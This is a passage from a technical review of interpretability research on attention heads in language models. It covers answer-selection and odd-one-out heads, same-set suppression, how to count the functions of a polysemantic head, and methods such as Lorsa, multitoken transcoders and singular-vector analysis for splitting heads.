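The same methods revealed much less about the answer-selection head, which is in the middle of the model. None of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions, and the tokens it attended to gave only a vague idea of what it was doing. Its queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud. This is weak evidence that the head has a single function, because the plots show only the directions with the most variation.

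Feature pairs were more informative. In every example that Luger and colleagues examined this way, the head copied content stored at the source, much as an induction head does, but what determined the source varied. The examples included a multiple-choice question, a function that classifies sentiment, and a dialogue between two speakers. In each, a feature at the source marked some content as relevant, and a feature at the destination indicated that the model was about to produce content with that mark. The researchers suggest that the head helps the model repeat earlier content by identifying what the model is about to mention.

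The difficulty is that the examples had no features in common. The head might have one general rule, or it might have many separate rules that look alike. Consider two toy heads that handle only multiple-choice questions and sentiment. The table gives $M_{ab}$, which measures how well each destination feature matches each source feature:

| Toy head | Feature at the destination | Match with "correct answer" | Match with "relevant sentiment" |
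|---|---|---|---|
| One general rule | About to answer a question | 5 | 5 |
| One general rule | About to state a sentiment | 5 | 5 |
| Two separate rules | About to answer a question | 5 | 0 |
| Two separate rules | About to state a sentiment | 0 | 5 |

The two heads would behave identically on ordinary text if questions and sentiment labels never appeared together. A researcher could then distinguish them by examining their weights, but not by reading more examples.

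Luger and colleagues therefore looked at the weights. They passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and searched for other features that produced similar keys. The closest ones also marked relevant content, but in a wider range of contexts than multiple-choice questions. These features were nearly at right angles to each other in the residual stream, so the head's weights had made their keys similar. They found the same pattern among the queries. If two source features produce identical keys, every query must match them equally well, as in the toy head with one general rule. In the line-width head, by contrast, the closest features to a year feature were all about years.

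This is the best evidence that the answer-selection head has one function, because it applies even to pairs of features that never occur together in ordinary text. Luger and colleagues call a single function their "best guess" but remain unsure, because they have examined only a handful of examples and features and can't yet describe the function precisely enough to notice when an example doesn't fit.

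A further difficulty comes from Llama 3 models, which the post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* tested on prompts that gave the options before the question. A token can't receive information from later tokens, so the models couldn't mark the correct option while reading it. Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct still got 91.8% right on a set of easy science questions, compared with 98.6% when the question came first. Nearly the same heads contributed most to the right answer with both orders.

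If Haiku's head also works when the options come first, "copies content marked as relevant" would be too narrow a description, because the content would not be marked yet. "Copies what the model is about to mention" would still fit. But the Llama heads may use different features in the two cases, as the post acknowledges, and nobody has shown that Haiku's head behaves the same way.

### The odd-one-out head

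The next head had not been labeled before. It attended from and to tokens that were mostly places, with some people and sports teams, but the connections between them were puzzling. In one basketball passage, it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although Jason Kidd is more famous as a Nets player.

Luger and colleagues suspected that the head attended to things that don't belong, and wrote sentences to test this. From "Madrid", it attended to Lionel Messi, who had not played for Real Madrid, instead of Luka Modrić, who had. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only country listed that is not in Europe.

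They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, though one of the cities was elsewhere. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Picking a city at random would have given about 20%.

The explanation lies in the head's queries and keys. The researchers computed a query for each country and a key for each city, and subtracted the average query or key. They then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions:

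| Vectors compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| A country's query and the keys of its own cities | −0.47 |
| A country's query and the keys of cities elsewhere | +0.01 |
| A country and its own cities in the residual stream | +0.17 |

A country and its cities start out slightly similar, and the head's weights reverse the relationship. The foreign city gets most of the attention because the head gives little to the country's own cities, not because it responds especially strongly to foreign ones. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression.

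To see how strong the effect could be, suppose that a similarity of 1 would add 8 to the attention score. The score for each of the country's own cities would then fall by about 3.8, while the foreign city's would rise by about 0.1. After the softmax, the foreign city would get 92% of the attention given to the five cities, and each of the others would get about 2%.

The researchers also found the mechanism in a passage from their text sample, where it was much harder to see. At "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", the head gave 0.87 of its attention to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The passage was about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written Zambian features at "a". The odd-one-out head matched those features rather than the word itself.

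Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, attention was 0.10. Across the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27.

These results are good evidence of same-set suppression outside the test sentences, but they don't fully explain the original 0.87. If any country other than Zambia had the same effect, the median should have been close to 0.87, but it was less than a third of that. Something more specific to Ivory Coast, or to the wording of the passage, must have contributed. The largest feature pair in this example also joined an Ivory Coast feature with a Zambian one and raised the score, whereas a country's query was neutral towards foreign cities on average.

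Same-set suppression also leaves many of the head's other examples unexplained. Some have nothing to do with places, and in others the head attends between places in the same region, with no odd one out. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what the head does with places. Some of the examples that don't seem to fit may depend on features that earlier heads wrote, as at "a", while others may involve separate functions.

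The 98% result can't distinguish these possibilities, because every test sentence contained a foreign city. It measures how reliable the rule is on such sentences, but not how much of the head's activity the rule covers. To estimate coverage, researchers could cancel the suppression between a country and its own cities, leave the head's other matches unchanged, and measure how much the head's output changes on a random sample of text.

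The purpose of the suppression is also unclear, because the researchers mainly studied where the head attends. It may help the model detect errors. Kamath and colleagues had found "discordance heads" that respond to false statements. Given a question about whether a banana is red, these heads attend from "red" to "banana" and output a signal that the two don't match. The same heads respond to a wrong sum, such as 18 + 6 = 23. Amplifying the output of one such head was enough to change the model's answer between yes and no. A similar experiment could test whether the odd-one-out head affects predictions in this way.

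### When two behaviours count as one function

A broad enough description can make almost any set of behaviours look like one function. For example, the line-width head's behaviours all fit "attends from the end of a unit to its start", if lines, years and words are units. But if this description were right, the head would also attend from the end of a sentence to its beginning, and from a closing bracket to an opening one. Luger and colleagues don't report either behaviour among the examples they read, so the description seems to be wrong.

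Combining only the years and split words is more reasonable. "Attends from a later piece of a split item to its first piece" covers both, and both probably help later layers treat the pieces as a whole. A description that covered only years would also fail at the 1986 cut-off, so the cut-off is no reason to prefer separate descriptions. The separate clusters suggest separate mechanisms, but one function can involve several mechanisms. For example, when Claude Haiku 3.5 completed "Aunt Mary" with "Sue", Kamath and colleagues found two independent matches that helped the model find the name, one for the word after an earlier "Mary" and one for names of aunts and uncles.

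The combined description also predicts that the head will join the pieces of split surnames and phone numbers. If it does, it would be better to say the head has two functions, joining pieces and measuring lines. Otherwise, three is the better count, but the head is polysemantic in both cases.

A newly found behaviour may be a second function, or it may show that the description of the first was too narrow. Christopher Olah, an Anthropic researcher, gives the example of a neuron that seems to detect golden retrievers but turns out to respond to other dogs with the same floppy ears. The neuron still has only one function. The answer-selection head may be a similar case, but measuring lines and joining words have too little in common to be a single function.

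"Relevant" is a risky word in a description, though, because once readers know that the head attended to a token, they can usually find a way that it was relevant. A fairer test would be to give someone the description and a new passage, without the attention pattern, and ask them to predict where the head attends. If the general description adds something, they should predict much better than someone who has only a list of the examples found so far.

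*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) scores descriptions in a similar way. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every head in GPT-2 Small and wrote rules to predict when each feature would be active. They measured precision, the share of a rule's positive predictions that were right, and recall, the share of active cases the rule found. By convention, a rule that never predicted activity got perfect precision, so precision meant little without recall.

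For each feature, they used the 100 passages where it was most active and 100 where it was inactive, and held out half of each group for testing. This balance makes a rule look more precise than it would be on ordinary text. If a rule finds 95% of active cases and wrongly flags 5% of inactive ones, its precision is 95% when the two are equally common. But if the feature is active at only 1 position in 1,000, then 100,000 positions would produce 95 correct predictions and 4,995 false ones, for a precision of about 2%. The test also leaves out passages where the feature is only weakly active.

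A good description should also distinguish a head from others in the model. "Copies what the model is about to mention" would fit many induction heads and name movers, so we would learn little about the answer-selection head in particular from a high score. Giving every head its own name, however, makes it harder to see how the heads are related. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) argues that naming heads after tasks or patterns has had this effect, producing something like a dictionary.

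In their research on line breaks, Gurnee and colleagues checked the counting heads on more varied text. They found that some heads that usually attend from a newline to the previous newline sometimes attended to "@@" instead. This happened in records of changes to computer code, where "@@" is a delimiter and the characters before it may not count towards the line. Both behaviours fit a broader description, "finds where to start counting the line". The researchers used this description to predict that inserting "@@" into ordinary prose would disrupt the model's line breaks.

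They were right. In the prompt about aluminum, the heads attended to the inserted "@@" as well as to the previous newline, and the model became much less likely to predict a newline, which originally had a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 pairs of characters they tried had a moderate effect. The few that caused substantial disruption were mostly associated with code, such as ">>" and "||".

Functions are best counted on ordinary text, because it shows which behaviours help the model and how much. Unusual text is better for checking whether a description of the mechanism is correct. Olah argues that both matter for safety. Olah once formed a simple account of a model by studying it only on arithmetic, but the account failed on the full range of training text, where the same components were often mainly doing other things. But Olah's main concern is whether models will be safe on text unlike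 their training data, and a summary of what usually happens may not predict that. For example, the description "attends to the previous newline" would have seemed accurate on ordinary prose, but it could not have predicted the error in the "@@" experiment. That error doesn't add another function, because the heads were still locating the start of the line, but incorrectly.

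## Splitting a head into separate functions

The line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 seems to use separate mechanisms for years, split words and newlines. The strongest test would be to separate them. Luger and colleagues propose finding weights for three attention heads that each perform one of the behaviours, then checking that the three together reproduce the original head's output. They had not done this when they published HeadVis in May 2026, and nobody appears to have published such a split since. In January 2026, Kadem and Zheng had described isolating the functions within a head as an open problem.

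Several existing methods come close, but they break up whole layers or weight matrices and produce units much smaller than a head.

### What a successful split would need

A split tests more than a set of examples can, because any behaviour the researchers had overlooked would leave an error. If the original head writes $h$ and the new heads write $h^{(1)}$, $h^{(2)}$ and $h^{(3)}$, one measure of the error on ordinary text is the fraction of variance unexplained:

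$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \sum_k h^{(k)} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

A perfect split scores 0, and always writing the head's average output, $\bar h$, scores 1.

A successful split needs more than a low error, because three heads that each had the original attention pattern and a third of the original OV matrix would have an error of 0 without separating anything. Each new head also has to perform only one behaviour, and removing it should harm predictions only where that behaviour helps.

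Some polysemantic heads can't pass exactly, because their functions compete for attention. Suppose we split the earlier toy head into one head that copies "Oxford" and another that turns "March" into "April", and each keeps the option of resting on the first token:

| Cues present | Original head adds | The two new heads add |
|---|---|---|
| Induction only | 3.8 to "Oxford" | 3.8 to "Oxford", 0.2 to "April" |
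| Both | About 2 to each | 3.8 to each |

When both cues are present, the original head has to divide its attention between them, but the new heads don't. This difference should rarely affect the line-width head, because a newline, the end of a year and the end of a split word are different destination tokens. The line-width head is therefore a good first candidate for splitting.

It is also hard to know when to stop splitting. We could divide an induction head into one head that copies names and another that copies everything else, and the two would reproduce the original. But each would need its own copy of the same matching rule. Jermyn and colleagues found a penalty that discourages this kind of duplication when they trained a layer of many heads to imitate an ordinary attention layer. They charged each head

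$$\left( \lVert W_Q^\top W_K \rVert_* \; \lVert W_O W_V \rVert_* \right)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ measures the size of a matrix and grows with the number of independent directions it uses. Take $\beta = 0.75$:

- Two unrelated functions each need a QK circuit and an OV circuit of size 1. One head for both costs $(2 \times 2)^{0.75} \approx 2.8$, while two heads cost 2, so splitting is cheaper.
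- One function uses a single matching rule of size 1 to copy two kinds of content, each of size 1. One head costs $(1 \times 2)^{0.75} \approx 1.7$, while two heads cost 2, so keeping it whole is cheaper.

This is close to what we want from a count of functions. In practice, some heads in the new layer learned fixed three-token patterns and others seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues blamed this mainly on training problems and moved on to simpler methods.

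### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, also replaced whole layers, but with much simpler heads. Their method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), trains thousands of small units to predict an attention layer's output from its input. Each unit works as follows:

1. It computes an attention pattern $A$ from queries and keys, as an ordinary head does.
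2. At each source token, it reads a single number, which measures how far the residual stream points in one direction, $w_v$.
3. It averages these numbers, weighted by attention, to get its activation, $z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(w_v \cdot x_j)$.
4. If $z_i$ is among the largest activations at that position, the unit writes $z_i w_o$, a multiple of one fixed vector. Otherwise it writes nothing.

In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads in each layer, and 64 of them are active at each position. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 units replace 32 heads, and 128 are active.

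The units are not fully independent, because each group of 64 units in Pythia shares one set of query and key weights. Each layer therefore has only 96 separate QK circuits. He et al. would have preferred simpler queries and keys, but the replacement became much less accurate when they made these vectors shorter than those in the original heads.

One unit performs induction only for the word "you". It reads features for "you" at the source and writes in a direction that raises the logit for "you". About half of its output corresponds to head 5.0 of Pythia-160M and half to head 5.7, which are both induction heads.

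Lorsa also recovered units for copying names, succession, copy suppression, acronyms and resting attention on the first token. But the example units for acronyms and succession are in different layers, so they don't show that Lorsa can separate those two functions when one head performs both, as head 12.0 in Pythia-1.4B does.

In Llama, He and colleagues found units that work together on arithmetic. Given "36+62=", one unit responds because the first number is between 27 and 43, another because it ends in 4, 5 or 6, and a third because it ends in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. What a unit responds to can also change with context. One unit responds to any second number ending in 2 in an addition, but only to 2 or 12 in a multiplication.

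In one set of comparisons, the replacement left about 11% of the variance in a layer's output unexplained. This error is fairly small, but it could include everything a rare function contributes to the output. The errors also tended to resemble those of sparse autoencoders trained on the same layers, which suggests that both methods miss some of the same things.

Many units are spread over more than one of the original heads, which also complicates the splitting test. In Pythia-160M, about half the units came mainly from one head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more, though the main text gives a lower figure, 25%, for units spread over several heads. To split one chosen head, researchers would probably have to train the units on that head's output alone.

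The team has since combined Lorsa with transcoders, small networks that imitate MLP layers using readable features. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, researchers can use the combination to trace how Qwen3-1.7B, another open model, reaches a prediction.

### Multitoken transcoders

Jermyn and colleagues extended transcoders to attention in a different way. Instead of learning new attention patterns, their multitoken transcoder reuses the original heads' patterns. It has three parts:

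1. An encoder reads the residual stream at each source token and computes how active each feature is there.
2. Each feature has a list of weights, one for each head in the layer, called its head loading vector. These weights combine the heads' attention patterns into a single pattern, which moves the feature's activity to the destination.
3. A decoder converts the activity that arrives into a vector and writes it.

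If $e_j$ is a feature's activity at source $j$ and $c_h$ is its weight for head $h$, the activity that arrives at destination $i$ is

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \Big( \sum_h c_h A^{(h)}_{ij} \Big)\, e_j$$

The weights can be negative, as in the earlier example of two heads that share two factors. Jermyn and colleagues saw many features with a positive weight on the current token and a negative weight on the previous one, so these features respond to a change between neighbouring tokens. The researchers don't know what the features are for.

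Researchers trained a transcoder with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a list of 1s. Features for induction relied mainly on heads already known to perform it. When they restricted each feature to one head, the transcoder needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and more of its features connected apparently unrelated tokens.

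A multitoken transcoder could separate the toy head's two functions even though it reuses the head's whole attention pattern. One feature's encoder could respond only to "Oxford" and another's only to "March", so each feature would carry information from only one source. But because the transcoder takes its attention pattern from the original head, it couldn't explain why that head attends to "Oxford" in one passage and "March" in another, and it doesn't produce separate heads that could run without the original.

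*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) trained a separate encoder on the output of each attention head in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Each unit therefore belongs to one head instead of mixing several, but this method can't explain where a head attends either.

### Reading a head through its singular vectors

We can also break up a head's weights without training a replacement. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, from September 2026, does this with singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

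$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_i \lambda_i\, q_i k_i^\top, \qquad W_O W_V = \sum_i \omega_i\, o_i v_i^\top$$

The singular vectors $q_i$, $k_i$, $o_i$ and $v_i$ are directions in the residual stream. If the destination points along $q_i$ and the source points along $k_i$, the attention score rises in proportion to the singular value $\lambda_i$. The head then reads the source along each $v_i$ and writes along the matching $o_i$, with a strength set by the singular value $\omega_i$.

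The researchers took the three strongest query, key and value vectors from each of the 512 heads in Llama 3.2-1B. An automatic method described each vector based on text that activated it, then used F1, a score that combines precision and recall, to measure how well the description predicted which other text would activate it. Random guessing would score 0.143.

In head 11.25, one query vector was described as "words related to celebrating cultural or religious festivals", and its matching key vector responded to months, holidays and seasonal events. Both scored at least 0.96. In a test passage, the head attended from "pumpkin" to "Halloween", and two of its value vectors responded to Christmas and Halloween. This attention weakened when the researchers set the query-key pair's singular value to zero. Other vectors in the head concerned location, which the researchers take as evidence that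 one head can have several roles.

The high scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers acknowledge that automatic methods can write plausible descriptions even of random directions, and that many of the singular vectors scored zero. The ablation is better evidence that the Halloween pair affects attention, but it doesn't show how much the pair affects the model's predictions. The analysis also covers only three of up to 64 pieces in each circuit.

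Singular vectors may not match functions at all, because the decomposition forces all the vectors of one kind to be at right angles. The researchers note that one vector could mix several features, and that one feature could need several vectors. The toy head shows how this could happen. Its induction match links a destination direction $a$ with a source direction $a'$, and its ordinal match links $b$ with $b'$. If the directions have length one and are at right angles, and the two matches are equally strong, then

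$$a a'^\top + b b'^\top = \tfrac12 (a+b)(a'+b')^\top + \tfrac12 (a-b)(a'-b')^\top$$

Both sides are valid singular value decompositions of the same matrix. The left side separates the functions, while each piece on the right mixes them, but the weights give no reason to prefer the left.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) identifies conditions under which a head's singular vectors match features, and reports evidence of such matches in GPT-2 and Pythia. Several features can match singular vectors at once only if the features are nearly at right angles to each other.

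An earlier study, *Beyond Components* (2025), used singular vectors to argue that GPT-2 Small's head 9.9 combines three functions: recognising names, favouring new ones and inhibiting others. But it tested the head on sentences like the one about Mary and John, where all three could be steps in choosing the name that isn't repeated.

### Pieces that add up to the original weights

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes a method that breaks each weight matrix into pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. These directions don't have to be at right angles to each other. The pieces and a small remainder add up exactly to the original matrix. Researchers at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The training favours pieces that matter at few positions, and penalises any piece that seems unimportant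 if removing it along with others changes the predictions.

This method came closest to splitting a head in its analysis of head 1.1, which gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. One query piece, active almost everywhere, matches two different key pieces:

- The first key piece is also active almost everywhere, and the match is strongest for nearby tokens. Leaving out this match removes the attention to recent tokens.
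- The second is active mainly at punctuation, brackets and newlines. This match draws attention back to the boundaries between parts of the text.

The researchers could therefore separate two behaviours within one head's attention scores. But the behaviours share a query piece, and both appear in most other heads in the layer. The researchers suggest that attention to boundaries helps with tasks such as closing brackets, but they didn't test this, so it may not be a separate function.

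The pieces reproduce the model only roughly. When the model ran with only the pieces the method marked as important at each position, its average loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about the level it had reached after 12% of its training.

### Why many units may be one function

Lorsa's list of units for Pythia-160M includes induction for "ve", for last names, for abbreviations, for text in Italian, and for words after "and" or "with". Like the single-token induction features that sparse autoencoders find, these could all be fragments of one function.

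Luger and colleagues object that Lorsa, multitoken transcoders and the sparse autoencoders used to survey GPT-2 Small all use units that write in a single direction. A head must write different outputs to copy "Oxford" and "March", so one such unit can't copy both. Succession has the same problem, because "April" and "15" need different outputs.

Suppose one head only copies, using 64 independent directions, and another uses 60 directions to copy and 4 to count. A method would need at least 64 single-direction units to reproduce either head exactly, so we can't tell from the number of units which head is polysemantic. Luger and colleagues expect a good decomposition to represent the line-width head's behaviours as three features and the answer-selection head as one feature with many directions.

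Jermyn and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem in 2025. If one function needs many directions, its features should share an attention pattern and so have similar head loading vectors. They found clusters of features with similar vectors, including one for induction, one for induction in code and one that seemed to predict delimiters. Counting clusters instead of features might therefore give a better estimate of the number of functions.

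However, the clusters had no natural size. When the researchers divided the features into different numbers of clusters, cluster sizes always ranged smoothly from many small clusters to a few large ones. They concluded that functions may vary continuously in how many directions they use, so the number of functions would depend on how finely a researcher divided them.

Clustering by attention pattern also can't separate functions that share a head. If a transcoder had one feature for succession and one for acronyms, and both relied entirely on head 12.0, they would have the same head loading vector and so fall into the same cluster.

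He and colleagues give a different reason for counting their units separately. They acknowledge that a group of units with shared queries and keys is almost identical to an ordinary head, except that only some of its output directions are active at a time. But they found that units in a group often do related but distinct things, and sometimes do things with no clear connection. This is a good reason not to merge every group automatically, but it doesn't show that two related units are separate functions.

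The Goodfire researchers have a better answer to a related worry, that a method will keep producing narrower units if it has room for them. Their method used about 6,500 to 7,000 pieces even when they gave it between half and four times the usual number, whereas the transcoders they tested used more units as they got larger. A stable count is less likely to be an artefact of the method's size, but these pieces, too, each write in a single direction, so a function such as copying could still need many of them. The researchers developed a way to group pieces into larger components but rarely used it, because they could usually interpret the pieces individually.

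Allowing units to write in several directions would avoid some of this fragmentation but make the units harder to interpret. Jermyn and colleagues suggest training transcoders with units of different sizes. Luger and colleagues hope that most functions need only two to six directions but suspect that some may need nearly as many as a whole head has.

They recommend trying the existing methods on a few early heads that people can already understand. A method might split the line-width head into 40 units, but it would still be useful if each unit handled only years, only split words or only newlines. Researchers could then add up the units in each group and check whether the three sums behave like three separate heads.
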